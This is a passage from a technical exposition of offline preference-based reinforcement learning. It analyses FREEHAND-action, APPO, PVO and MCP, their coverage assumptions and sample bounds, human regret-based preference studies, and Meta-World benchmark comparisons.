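The optimal advantage A⋆_h(s, a) is Q⋆_h(s, a) minus the Q⋆_h value of the best action in s. It is zero for the best action, and for any other action it is minus the expected total reward lost by taking that action instead. Because the same value is subtracted for every action in s, the difference between two actions' advantages equals the difference between their Q⋆ values, so the learner can fit advantages instead of Q⋆. FREEHAND-action has two steps.

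1. For each step h, find the advantage function Â_h in a given class that makes the labels at that step most probable.
2. In state s at step h, take the action with the highest Â_h(s, a).

The learner only ranks actions within a state, so it needs no reference distribution, transition model or planning. The max-min problem that makes trajectory-based FREEHAND hard to compute becomes H separate logistic regressions. But the function class must contain the optimal advantage function, which depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the optimal advantage function identifies the best moves from every square, even though the reward function is very simple.

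### What the log must cover

For a candidate A_h, let ℓ be the squared error in the difference between the advantages of a₀ and a₁. The coverage coefficient C_act is the largest value, over all steps and candidates, of

E[ℓ] with s and a₀ from the optimal policy and a₁ uniformly random, divided by E[ℓ] with s, a₀ and a₁ from the log.

Zhan and colleagues show that C_act is at most the product of three numbers:

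- the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often the log contains it;
- the largest ratio between the probabilities that the optimal policy and the log's first action a₀ assign to the same action;
- one over the number of actions times the smallest probability of any action as the second action a₁.

So C_act is finite if the log contains the states that the optimal policy visits and, in those states, the optimal action sometimes appears as a₀ and every available action sometimes appears as a₁. The states in an old log are fixed, but whoever prepares the comparisons can choose the actions. If a₁ is uniformly random, the last number is 1. If the optimal policy also visits states up to three times as often as the log does, and a₀ is the optimal action a fifth of the time, C_act is at most 3 × 5 × 1 = 15. An earlier guarantee by Zhu and colleagues, for action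 comparisons with linear models, required the log to cover the entire state space.

Action comparisons solve the earlier counterexample, where every trajectory label was a coin flip. Step coverage there is 2, so C_act is at most 2 when a₁ is uniformly random. At each of the last two steps, the right action earns 1 more than the wrong one, and the judge prefers it 73% of the time.

### The margin assumption

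A small error in Â_h can change the learner's choice only where two actions are nearly equal. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume a soft margin. For every action a, every step and every α > 0, the probability that the optimal policy reaches a state where a is worse than the best action, but by less than α, is at most (α/α₀)^β. If the gaps between actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this holds with β = 1 and α₀ = 1. If no nonzero gap is smaller than α₀, it holds with β = ∞, which is a hard margin.

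The proof runs the optimal policy and counts the steps at which the learned policy would have chosen a worse action. Each such disagreement costs at most r_max, the largest possible total reward. A disagreement requires either a gap below some threshold α, which the margin assumption makes rare, or an error of at least α in the fitted difference. As in FREEHAND's analysis, maximum likelihood makes the average squared error small on the log, and C_act carries this over to the states that the optimal policy visits. Let

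X = c · κ_A² · C_act · log(H𝒩_A/δ) / N

be the resulting bound on the average squared error, where 𝒩_A is the largest bracketing number of the advantage classes and κ_A is the curvature constant for the range of advantage differences. By Markov's inequality, the expected number of disagreements is at most

H · |A| · [(α/α₀)^β + X/α²],

where |A| is the number of actions. The threshold appears only in the proof, so the proof can use the best value for it. This gives Theorem 5 in the form

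J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · H · |A| · r_max · (X/α₀²)^(β/(β+2)).

(The theorem as printed omits r_max, although the proof contains it. It also has a factor that tends to zero as β grows, which would mean no shortfall at all under a hard margin. With the best threshold, the factor is between 1 and 2.)

The table shows the smallest value of the expression in square brackets for X = 0.0001 and α₀ = 1, and how many times more labels the learner needs when the acceptable shortfall ε is halved.

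| Margin β | Smallest bracket | Labels needed for half of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.088 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4 times |
| 6 | 0.0018 | 2.5 times |
| ∞ | 0.0001 | 2 times |

The number of labels grows like 1/ε³ at β = 1, 1/ε² at β = 2 and 1/ε with a hard margin. Action comparisons therefore have a better rate than FREEHAND's 1/ε² only if β is above 2. In large problems, a rate much better than 1/ε isn't possible even with a hard margin, because many states that each appear less than once in N records on average may be missing from the log.

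N counts the labels for one step, so the total is HN. With a hard margin, the total is of order

H² · |A| · r_max · κ_A² · C_act · log(H𝒩_A/δ) / (α₀² ε),

which grows like H³ if the largest total reward is proportional to H.

These bounds are loose. Suppose that in the earlier chain with one state, two actions and 50 steps, the right action at each step earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. A majority vote over 23 labels per step (1,150 in total) keeps the expected shortfall below 0.5. For the same shortfall, the theorem's formula gives about two million labels per step, ignoring constants. One reason is that the proof counts each mistake as a loss of r_max = 50, while a mistake in the chain loses only 1.

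Action labels aren't always more informative than trajectory labels, either. On the same chain, about 460 comparisons of random trajectories would be enough for a learner that considers only the pairs whose actions differ at a given step and picks the action that was more often in the preferred trajectory. Each trajectory label provides a little information about many steps at once, but the judge has to look at two 50-step trajectories to give it.

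### A smaller curvature constant

The main benefit of action comparisons is in the curvature constant. While κ depends on the range of total rewards, κ_A depends on how much the worst single mistake reduces the total reward, because advantages lie between minus that reduction and zero. Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each move. A wrong turn usually reduces the total reward by 2, one for the move out and one for the move back, however long the route is. With a range of 2, κ_A is 9.5.

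The benefit disappears if one mistake can lose the whole reward for an episode. In a 50-step combination lock with a reward of 50 for opening it, the first wrong action loses all 50, so κ_A is as large as κ.

Action comparisons are also less affected by luck. In the earlier choice between a gamble and a safe option with expected rewards 1 apart, trajectory labels were informative only in rare upsets. Action labels depend directly on the expected values, so the better option wins 73% of the time, and 23 labels identify it in 99% of logs.

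### Why the learner can be greedy

FREEHAND-action is greedy, like the learners that failed in the earlier examples. But a small C_act requires every action to appear in comparisons at most of the states that the optimal policy visits, which rules out large errors there. The margin assumption then limits how often the remaining errors change the chosen action. If one of three actions appears as a₁ in only one of 1,001 comparisons, the algorithm has no safeguard against choosing it after a lucky win. The last number in the bound on C_act is then about 330, and the guarantee is much weaker.

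The fitted advantages can be completely wrong in states the optimal policy doesn't visit. The proof therefore counts a loss of the full r_max even when the learner picks a slightly worse action, because that action may lead to states without labels. The guarantee also applies only to the optimal policy, while FREEHAND's pessimism gives one for every policy the logged data covers.

The theorem does not account for exact ties. Suppose actions a and b are equally good at the first step, but a leads to state x and b to state y. In each of these states, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. If π⋆ takes a, C_act can be finite even if the log has no labels for y. The greedy learner chooses b in about half of all logs and then has to guess in y, so more data from the same distribution may not reduce its shortfall. The proof treats the choice of b as harmless because b is also optimal. The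 theorem holds if the best action is unique in every state that the optimal policy visits, or if the log covers all the optimal policies.

### Do people judge actions this way?

To label by Q⋆, a judge has to estimate how the episode would continue under optimal play. There is some evidence that people take the future into account. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two models of how people choose between short segments of a trajectory. The usual model uses the sum of rewards within the segment. The paper's alternative uses regret, the total expected return lost to the segment's mistakes, which equals minus the sum of its optimal advantages. For two single actions in the same state, the regret model is the same as the one FREEHAND-action uses.

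The accounts differ even in simple cases. If every move has a reward of −1, two moves towards a goal and two moves away from it have the same total reward, −2, but only the moves away have any regret.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid, earning 50 dollars for reaching the destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. Participants learned these rules and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The average negative log-likelihood per label (lower is better) was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, so the regret model gave the recorded choices a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward.

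The difference is modest, but other results also support the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment with the better change in position. Reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the learner had fewer than about 100 labels. With about 180 or more labels, reward functions fitted with either model always led to near-optimal driving.

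This task had no random transitions, so it could not show whether people judge a decision by its expected result or by how it turned out. Under the regret model, buying a bad lottery ticket is a mistake even if it wins. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) added tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random. With ten people in each group, answers shifted significantly towards regret when people were asked which path they would prefer to start with, but not when they were asked which path reflected better decision-making. The researchers had designed the first of these questions to make people consider where the van ended up.

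Teaching people to calculate regret had mixed results. Ten trained participants followed the regret model significantly more closely than a control group in the same task. But the effect disappeared when people trained in the delivery task and then gave preferences in a new spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause, and these participants reported more difficulty concentrating than those who learned to add up rewards. Even so, in the new task, the regret model fitted untrained people's preferences better than the summed-reward model fitted the preferences of people trained to add up rewards.

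These experiments support the assumption that judges look ahead, but not the stronger assumption that they know the optimal continuation. All of them used small grid worlds whose rewards the participants had learned, and none asked people to compare single actions without seeing the results. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) make a weaker assumption, that a person adds the rewards in a segment to their own estimate of the final state's value, which can be wrong. For example, a driving instructor who expects a learner to get lost may prefer the main road to a shortcut that would be best for an expert.

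### Methods that use regret

Regret is harder to fit than summed reward because optimal values change with every candidate reward. For linear rewards, Knox and colleagues avoid solving the planning problem again at each update by first calculating the expected future features under a fixed set of policies. They then approximate the optimal value for any candidate reward by multiplying these features by its weights and taking a smoothed maximum over the policies. Contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method by Hejna and co-workers, instead fits a policy directly to preferences under the regret model. FREEHAND-action also avoids calculating optimal values for each candidate reward because it fits advantages without a separate reward.

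### Advantage functions as step rewards

If judges imagine the episode continuing under some policy ρ instead of the optimal one, their labels reflect Q^ρ, the expected total reward from taking an action and then following ρ. Acting greedily on these values may not be optimal, but a theorem of Jia and colleagues shows how they could still be useful. Let A^ρ(s, a) be the advantage of taking action a in state s over following ρ from s. If a learner uses A^ρ as the reward at each step, the value of any policy π changes from J(π) to J(π) − J(ρ), because the advantage is the immediate reward plus the expected change in ρ's value from one state to the next, and these changes add up to −J(ρ) on average over a trajectory. Since J(ρ) is the same for every π, planning with A^ρ as the reward gives an optimal policy even if ρ is poor.

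The result allows for errors in estimating A^ρ and in planning. If the estimate has a root-mean-square error of e under some sampling distribution, and planning loses at most ε_alg, the shortfall is at most 2H · √C · e + ε_alg, where C measures how well that distribution covers all policies. Jia and colleagues assume known dynamics and estimate A^ρ by running ρ from chosen states, which can't be done with a fixed log alone.

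The theorem also helps explain what happens when people label by regret but the learner assumes they label by summed reward, a case studied in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The learner then treats the optimal advantage as a reward. If the learner fits the advantage exactly and all episodes have the same length, planning with that reward still gives an optimal policy.

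A two-step example from Jia and colleagues shows that using Q^ρ as the step reward can fail. The first action earns nothing and leads to a left or a right state. The actions in the left state earn 1 or 0, and those in the right state earn 2/3 or 1/2. Policy ρ goes left and takes the worse action in either state.

| Best route through | True reward | Sum of Q^ρ | Sum of A^ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left state | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
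| Right state | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

With Q^ρ as the reward, the planner goes right and loses 1/3, because the 1/2 that ρ would earn in the right-hand state is counted at both the first and second steps. Using the advantage instead avoids this double counting by subtracting the 1/2 at the second step.

FREEHAND-action would also go right if its labels reflected Q^ρ, because the first action's values are 0 for left and 1/2 for right. Planning with A^ρ would correct this, but comparisons within a state determine only the differences between advantages, so the learner also has to know which actions ρ would take in order to set their average advantage to zero. If it instead set the best action's advantage to zero in each state, as is correct for A⋆, the advantages would total −1/2 for going left and 0 for going right, and the planner would again go right.

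## APPO and PVO: pessimism without an explicit confidence set

FREEHAND searches its confidence set for the worst reward, which is impractical with neural networks. Two later algorithms, APPO and PVO, avoid building the set and run with standard neural-network training. Each has a theoretical guarantee, though it is weaker than FREEHAND's in some respect.

### FREEHAND with a penalty

Zhan and colleagues sketch a simple remedy in an appendix. They drop the requirement that the reward lie in the confidence set and instead penalise rewards that fit the labels badly:

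max over π, min over r, of D(π; r) − β · L(r).

Here D is the relative value and L is the log-likelihood of the labels. A smaller β lets the reward move further from the best fit and become more unfavourable to the policy.

The learner then alternates gradient steps on the policy and the reward. To update the policy, it simulates an episode and makes the actions in it more likely in proportion to the episode's reward under the current reward function. To update the reward, it lowers the reward of a simulated trajectory, raises the reward of a trajectory from the reference distribution and improves the fit to the label of one labelled pair. Simulating trajectories requires known dynamics.

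The β that matches a given slack depends on which trajectory the learner is evaluating, so no single β reproduces a fixed slack. In the earlier three-trajectory example, A won 700 of 1,000 comparisons with B, and C won its only comparison with A. A slack of 3 has the same effect as β ≈ 0.014 when the learner evaluates A and β ≈ 1.05 when it evaluates C. The penalised learner picks A if β is below 1 and C if β is above 1. At β = 5, C scores 2.9 and A scores 0.42.

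The appendix gives no theorem for this version, but part of the guarantee survives if the learner solves the max-min problem exactly. The true reward may now incur a penalty of order β log(𝒩/δ), because it fits the labels slightly worse than the best candidate. A reward with a typical error of e on logged pairs can lower the target's score by at most C_r · e, but it incurs a penalty of about βNe²/κ². The net reduction is therefore at most C_r²κ²/(4βN), and the shortfall is at most of order

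C_r²κ²/(βN) + β log(𝒩/δ).

With the best β, this matches FREEHAND's bound up to a constant. But the best β is proportional to C_r, which the learner doesn't know. If it sets β without C_r, the number of comparisons grows like C_r⁴ instead of C_r².

The larger loss is the computational guarantee. Alternating gradient steps on two neural networks may cycle or settle on a poor solution, so the learner is not guaranteed to solve the max-min problem.

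### The game in APPO

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICLR 2025, also treats the problem as a game between a policy and a reward, but uses a different penalty. It notes that the average log-likelihood with a fixed weight of 1 gives no guarantee. This is consistent with the formula above, where setting β = 1/N leaves the first term at order C_r²κ² however large N is.

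Its algorithm, APPO, first fits a reward r̂ to the labels by maximum likelihood. It then penalises any other reward r by its pair loss, the average over pairs of logged trajectories of

|[r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)] − [r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)]|.

The pair loss needs no labels, so the learner can compute it on any number of unlabelled pairs. Each policy's score is the minimum over all rewards r of D(π; r) + λ · (pair loss of r), with the logging policy as the reference.

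The weight λ sets how poorly covered a policy can be before its score may drop. If no trajectory is more than C_tr times as likely under the target policy as in the log, a reward that lowers the target's relative value by x has a pair loss of at least x/C_tr. When λ exceeds C_tr, the penalty is larger than the reduction, so the least favourable reward for the target is r̂, and the target keeps its fitted score. Policies with much worse coverage can score far below their fitted scores.

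In the three-trajectory example with λ = 10, A keeps its fitted score of 0.42, while C falls from 9.58 to about −9.4. Only about one logged pair in a thousand contains C, so changing its reward barely worsens the fit to the data. If λ is above about 1,000, however, C also keeps its fitted score and is selected.

If the learner solves this game exactly, the learned policy's score is at least the target's score, which is the target's relative value under r̂. The learned policy's score is also at most its true relative value plus λ times the pair loss of the true reward. If e is the typical error of r̂ on logged pairs, the shortfall is therefore guaranteed to be at most (√C_tr + λ) · e.

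### Replacing the reward with a critic

A simpler version, APPO-rollout, keeps the reward as a separate function. In each round, it runs the current policy to estimate the average reward and the value of each action. This requires known dynamics or access to the environment, but no new labels. Its theorem requires on the order of 1/ε² unlabelled pairs in the log, plus on the order of 1/ε² new episodes in each of about 1/ε² rounds.

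The main version, APPO, works with unknown dynamics and a fixed log. Like OPAC, it uses a critic f_h(s, a), but it calculates the reward from the critic:

r_f(s, a) = f_h(s, a) − the expected value of f_{h+1} in the next state under the current policy.

For example, if the critic gives an action a value of 7 and the next state an expected value of 5, the implied reward is 2. The algorithm has four steps.

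1. Fit r̂ to M labelled pairs, and fit a transition model to N unlabelled pairs.
2. Choose the critic that minimises the policy's estimated advantage over the log plus λ times the pair loss of the implied reward.
3. Update the policy with exponential weights, as in OPAC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and return an equal mixture of the policies.

The estimated advantage in step 2 is the same quantity that OPAC minimises. APPO doesn't choose the reward separately, so it doesn't need Bellman completeness, but it does need a realizable class of transition models.

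### What APPO's theorem requires

The theorem assumes that the reward is additive, that a single policy produced all the logged trajectories, and that the reward and transition classes contain the truth. The critic class must contain the value function of every policy under every candidate reward, although the proof uses only value functions under the true reward. The log must also have finite trajectory coverage C_tr for the optimal policy, and λ must be slightly above C_tr. With high probability, the shortfall is then at most of order

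C_tr · κ · √(H log(|ℛ|/δ)/M)
+ r_max · H · √(max{HT log(H|ℱ|/δ), log(H|𝒫|/δ)}/N)
+ r_max · H · √(log|A|/T),

where |ℛ|, |ℱ| and |𝒫| are the numbers of candidate rewards, critics and transition models for a step, and |A| is the number of actions.

The first term is the error from the labels. It contains H because the learner chooses a reward function for each of the H steps. The middle term is the error from the unlabelled data. It grows with the number of rounds because, as in OPAC, each round can multiply the number of possible policies. The last term comes from the gradual policy updates and shrinks with more rounds.

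Keeping the last term below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The middle term then requires about r_max⁴H⁵/ε⁴ unlabelled pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε takes four times as many labels and sixteen times as many unlabelled pairs. For a horizon of 25 and ε equal to a tenth of r_max, r_max⁴H⁵/ε⁴ is about 98 billion.

The middle term as printed also seems to be missing a factor of C_tr. The objective multiplies the pair loss by λ, so the sampling error in that loss should be multiplied by λ too, but the proof adds it without the factor. With this correction, the required number of unlabelled pairs would also grow like C_tr².

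The paper says APPO needs as much labelled data as FREEHAND-transition, but APPO's dependence on coverage is worse. Its bound on the number of labels contains C_tr², while FREEHAND's contains C_r², which is at most C_tr. In the earlier example with twenty coin-flip actions, C_tr² is about a trillion and C_r² is 10 for additive rewards. According to a footnote, C_tr can be replaced by a ratio of reward errors similar to C_r, and a λ of 4.5 would then be enough in this example.

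The paper also cites the lower bounds of Zhan and colleagues as evidence that trajectory coverage is essential, but those bounds don't establish this for APPO's own setting. With additive rewards and a single Markov logging policy, the results of Jia and colleagues require only step coverage.

### PVO: fitting values to differences between trajectories

In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) present PVO, a simpler algorithm with no alternating game and no λ. They now describe APPO, their earlier algorithm, as unstable, reporting that its results vary widely between runs and that it sometimes fails even after tuning.

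PVO begins, like APPO, by fitting r̂ to M labelled pairs and a transition model to N unlabelled pairs. (The two datasets may overlap.) It then chooses the critic f that minimises the value-alignment loss, the sum over unlabelled pairs of

([r_f(τ₀) − r_f(τ₁)] − [r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)])².

In PVO, the implied reward r_f uses the best action in the next state instead of the current policy's actions. PVO returns the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest f in each state.

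Standard offline methods minimise the squared Bellman error at each step, which treats every step reward in r̂ as correct. But the preference labels only constrain differences between trajectories' total rewards. The value-alignment loss therefore compares the sums of the Bellman errors along two trajectories. If the errors are 2, −1 and −1 on one trajectory and zero on the other, this loss is zero, while the squared errors add up to 6.

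The loss therefore doesn't fully determine the critic. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. Adding 5 to the value of every action in some later state raises the implied reward for leaving that state by 5 and lowers the implied reward for entering it by 5. Each trajectory's total implied reward stays the same, and so does the greedy policy, because the ranking of actions within the state doesn't change.

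#### The theorem and its coverage condition

PVO's theorem replaces single-policy coverage with a uniform coefficient C_μ. This is the largest ratio between the average error of an implied reward on a policy's trajectories, relative to the log, and its typical error on logged pairs. The maximum is over all critics and all greedy policies. With V_max as the largest critic value, and |ℛ|, |ℱ| and |𝒫| now counting reward functions and critics for the full episode and transition models, PVO reaches a shortfall of ε with

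M of order C_μ² κ² log(|ℛ|/δ)/ε² labelled pairs and
N of order C_μ² V_max² H² log(H|𝒫||ℱ|/δ)/ε² unlabelled pairs.

Halving ε takes four times as much of each kind of data. The bound has no factor of T because PVO fits a single critic. The theorem assumes that the critic class contains the value function of every policy, but the proof uses only the optimal value function.

The uniform condition appears because the algorithm in the theorem isn't pessimistic. The log has to cover whichever policy the algorithm chooses, as it would for any greedy learner. In the three-trajectory example, PVO would pick C after its single lucky win.

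Kang and Oh define C_μ using whole trajectories, but step coverage can bound it if a single Markov policy produced the log. Implied rewards are additive, so the earlier forecasting argument then applies and gives C_μ ≤ √(H · C_all/2), where C_all is the largest step coverage of any greedy policy.

They also use the squared loss in APPO and call the result PAC. Its theorem requires coverage of only the optimal policy, measured by a coefficient that is at most √C_tr, so the number of labels PAC needs scales better with coverage than APPO's does. PAC still needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ unlabelled pairs because it keeps the rounds of policy updates.

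| Algorithm | Labelled pairs | Unlabelled pairs | Policies the log must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND-transition | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | the target |
| APPO | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | the optimal policy |
| PAC | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | the optimal policy |
| PVO | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | every greedy policy |

All four theorems assume that the learner finds the best function in each class. For APPO and PVO, this means minimising ordinary losses over neural networks. This minimisation is not guaranteed to succeed either, but it is routine in practice, unlike FREEHAND's search over a confidence set.

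### The Meta-World tests

The main experiments for both algorithms use eight simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, such as closing a box, turning a dial and pressing a button from above. Choi and co-workers released the datasets in 2024. The "medium-replay" datasets contain all the data an online learner collected until its success rate reached about 50%. The "medium-expert" datasets mix trajectories from expert policies, including experts at other tasks, with trajectories from partly and fully random policies.

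The preference data consist of 500 or 1,000 pairs of randomly chosen 25-step segments, labelled by a script rather than a person. The script adds up the true rewards in each segment and marks the one with the higher total as preferred if the gap is above 12.5; otherwise it records a tie. Performance is the percentage of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Offline learners fail on the medium-replay datasets when the rewards are random or constant, so a good score there shows that the labels helped.

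The main competitor is a two-stage method. It fits the same reward model, uses it to assign a reward to every step, then runs implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that never evaluates actions outside the log. The table shows medium-replay scores with 1,000 labels, as means and standard deviations over five runs. The two-stage method appears twice because the two papers ran it with different settings.

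| Task | Two-stage, 2025 | Two-stage, 2026 | APPO | PVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-close | 27 ± 15 | 41 ± 22 | 34 ± 18 | 59 ± 17 |
| Dial-turn | 69 ± 5 | 77 ± 11 | 81 ± 7 | 84 ± 5 |
| Drawer-open | 98 ± 3 | 100 ± 1 | 99 ± 3 | 100 ± 0 |
| Lever-pull | 89 ± 4 | 87 ± 6 | 77 ± 4 | 97 ± 3 |
| Sweep-into | 26 ± 6 | 24 ± 6 | 18 ± 11 | 28 ± 4 |
| Sweep | 88 ± 8 | 99 ± 1 | 17 ± 12 | 94 ± 6 |
| Button-press | 8 ± 6 | 20 ± 5 | 59 ± 19 | 43 ± 19 |
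| Button-press, with wall | 0 ± 0 | 22 ± 5 | 63 ± 18 | 48 ± 15 |
| Average | 51 | 59 | 56 | 69 |

Better tuning eliminated APPO's 2025 lead over the two-stage method. The published settings for the two baselines differ in one number, which controls how strongly the policy favours actions with high estimated values. Changing it from 3 to 10 raised the baseline's average from 51 to 59, above APPO's 56. APPO's average also depends heavily on the two button tasks. On the other six tasks, APPO scored 54 and the retuned baseline scored 71.

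PVO's ten-point lead over the retuned baseline is about four times its standard error, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain it. With 500 labels, PVO averaged 66, while the baseline and APPO both averaged 54. Three other preference-based methods did worse, averaging between 15 and 40 across the two label counts.

On the medium-expert data, APPO's instability was much more obvious. Averaged over both label counts, it scored 24, compared with 63 for the baseline and 71 for PVO. With 1,000 labels, PVO's advantage over the baseline came entirely from dial-turn, where it scored 77 and the baseline scored 27. Over the other seven tasks, the baseline was slightly ahead, by 74 to 72.

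Kang and Oh also tested three simulated walking and running tasks from DMControl, another standard benchmark. PVO's average return was 509, compared with 484 for the baseline and 337 for APPO. PVO did clearly better than the baseline on the cheetah-like robot's running task, worse on two-legged walking, and about the same on four-legged walking.

The best evidence for the value-alignment loss is the comparison between PVO and IQL, because the tested version of PVO is IQL with this loss in place of the usual one and otherwise the same networks and settings. The same replacement also improved two other offline algorithms, TD3+BC and XQL. Kang and Oh hypothesize that ordinary Bellman updates can amplify errors in the reward model, while the new loss spreads them over the trajectory. The scores alone cannot confirm this explanation.

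Preference labels may not be the main limit on performance in these tests. With 1,000 labels, APPO scored 81 on dial-turn, while IQL with the true reward at every step scored 75. APPO did better without the true rewards, so its advantage must come from something else, probably a better match between the offline algorithm and the dataset.

### How the tests differ from the theorems

The theorems assume comparisons of whole episodes, whereas a 25-step segment is a twentieth of a 500-step medium-expert episode. Shorter comparisons make it easier to tell which steps mattered, and they reduce the range of possible reward differences. But a segment can start in the middle of an episode and end before the consequences of an action appear, which the theorems don't cover.

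The scripted labels remove most of the difficulty of human judgement, because they follow an additive reward by construction and never contradict one another. But they don't follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model exactly. Under that model, on the environment's own reward scale, a segment with a 5-point lead wins more than 99% of the time, while the script labels the pair a tie. A script with a sharp threshold also makes the curvature constant κ infinite, and therefore not useful, because its response is flat almost everywhere.

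The tested algorithms also differ from the ones in the theorems, because both replace the transition model with the logged next state. When transitions are random, this adds ordinary variation in the next state to the loss. Kang and Oh compared PVO with a version that learns a transition model and found no consistent difference, with averages of 69 and 71 on medium-replay data with 1,000 labels. But Meta-World's physics is deterministic, so this comparison provides little evidence about environments with random transitions.

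The tested version of PVO is also more conservative than the greedy algorithm analyzed in its theorem. It uses IQL, which trains the policy to imitate logged actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. This keeps the policy close to the logged data, which may explain why PVO works without the uniform coverage that the theorem requires.

The experiments don't test whether realizability holds. A neural network can predict held-out labels well even if its class doesn't contain the true reward, and a robot can complete its task with a reward function that is wrong in many states. APPO's theorem also requires λ to exceed a coverage coefficient that nobody can calculate from the logged data, and the experiments use one tuned weight for all the tasks.

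### When overestimated rewards undo pessimism

The cautious offline algorithms used in two-stage methods may not protect against errors in the reward, as Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) explained in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Algorithms such as IQL avoid actions that the log doesn't contain, but they use the step rewards they receive as if they were correct.

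The example is a small deterministic problem with four logged trajectories. One goes through states 1, 3 and 5, and another through states 1, 4 and 6. The other two start in state 2, pass through state 4 and end in state 5 or 6. From state 1, the best route is through state 3. But if the reward model gives the step from 4 to 5 a reward of 3 instead of the true 2, the route 1–4–5 looks better. No logged trajectory follows that route, but the log contains each of its steps, so pessimism about unfamiliar actions does not prevent this error.

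More labels would correct this mistake, because the total for route 1–4–5 equals the total for 1–4–6 plus the total for 2–4–5 minus the total for 2–4–6. If the learner knew the differences between the logged totals accurately, it would also know how good the unlogged route is. With one label per pair, it knows only which trajectory won, so its estimates of the step rewards can be far off.

Tu and colleagues proposed DTR, which combines a value function with a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that imitates logged trajectories according to their total reward. Early in training the policy mostly imitates trajectories with high estimated totals, and the value function gradually gains influence. DTR also trains several reward models and puts their outputs on a common scale before averaging them.

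Unlike the Meta-World tests, their experiments used labels from crowdsourced human annotators. On nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running, DTR averaged 83, compared with 73 for the two-stage method with IQL. Keeping the value function's influence constant during training lowered DTR's average on these datasets to 80. On six robot-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49 and the two-stage method 38. The higher scores support DTR's remedy, but they don't show that overestimated rewards caused the baseline's failures. The theorem in the same paper applies to a learner that minimises over a likelihood-based confidence set, and DTR doesn't build one.

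Results on one benchmark may also be a poor guide to results on another. Flow to Better, a method that generates improved trajectories and imitates them, averaged 77 on the nine walking, hopping and running datasets, ahead of the two-stage method. When Kang and Oh ran it on the eight Meta-World tasks with 1,000 labels, it scored 98 on drawer-open, 63 on sweep-into and zero on the other six.

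## MCP: penalties on the reward and transition models

Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), which Wang and Zhou presented at ICLR 2026, uses a reward model and a transition model, like FREEHAND-transition, but replaces the two confidence sets with two penalties. It has no critic, whereas APPO and PVO need a class of critics that contains the right value functions.

### The algorithm

MCP first fits a reward r̂ to the labels and a transition model P̂ to the recorded next states, both by maximum likelihood. It then starts from a policy that picks every action with equal probability and repeats two steps for T rounds.

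1. Find the reward r_t and dynamics P_t that minimise D(π_t; r, P) + λ₁ · E₁(r) + λ₂ · E₂(P), where π_t is the current policy and D is its value relative to the reference.
2. Simulate π_t under r_t and P_t. In each state, make actions more likely if the simulated trajectories that take them earn more, using the same exponential weights (a form of mirror descent) as OPAC and APPO.

MCP returns an equal mixture of the T policies. The reward penalty E₁ is APPO's pair loss. The transition penalty E₂ sums the absolute differences between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to the next state in each recorded transition, then averages these sums over the logged pairs.

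The earlier hospital log illustrates the second penalty. It contains treatment A 1,000 times, with 900 recoveries, and treatment B once, with a recovery. If a recovery is worth 1 and the penalty is averaged over the 1,001 records for simplicity, lowering B's recovery probability by x makes a policy of always using B look worse by x but adds only λ₂x/1,001 to the penalty. The same change to A adds about λ₂x. With λ₂ = 10, the worst model for B sets its recovery probability to 0, while the worst model for A leaves it at 0.9, so A looks better. Both probabilities fall to 0 if λ₂ is below about 1, while above 1,001 both keep their fitted values and B looks better.

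### The theorem

Two coefficients measure how well the log covers the target policy. C_R is the ratio of a candidate reward's average absolute error in reward differences on target–reference pairs to the same average on logged pairs, maximized over all candidate rewards. C_D is the corresponding ratio for the dynamics, with per-step errors measured in total variation. If the reference trajectories have the same distribution as the logged ones, C_R is at most trajectory coverage and C_D is at most step coverage.

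Theorem 4.1 assumes that the true reward and dynamics are in their classes. With N labelled pairs, and λ₁ and λ₂ set from the coverage coefficients, it bounds the shortfall J(π_tar) − J(π̂) by a constant times

r_max · √(log|A|/T)
+ κ · r_max · C_R · √(log(𝒩/δ)/N)
+ r_max · H · (C_D + M_P) · √(log(𝒩_P/δ)/N).

The first term arises because the policy improves gradually, and it shrinks with more rounds. With two actions and the constants in the proof, about 550 rounds bring it below a tenth of r_max. The corresponding term in APPO's bound has an extra factor of H because the policy changes at every step of the episode. MCP's proof leaves out the sum over steps that produces this factor. With the sum included, the number of rounds needed at a horizon of 25 rises from about 550 to about 350,000.

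The middle term is the error from the labels. Its factor κ · r_max is larger than necessary, since the proof gives κ + r_max. The last term is the error from the dynamics, and it contains a quantity, M_P, that is not in FREEHAND-transition's bound. M_P is the largest ratio, over all rounds and steps, between P_t's error on the states and actions that π_t visits and P_t's error on the log.

If the target is the logging policy itself, both coverage coefficients are 1. Wang and Zhou conclude that after many rounds MCP falls short of the logging policy by at most the order of

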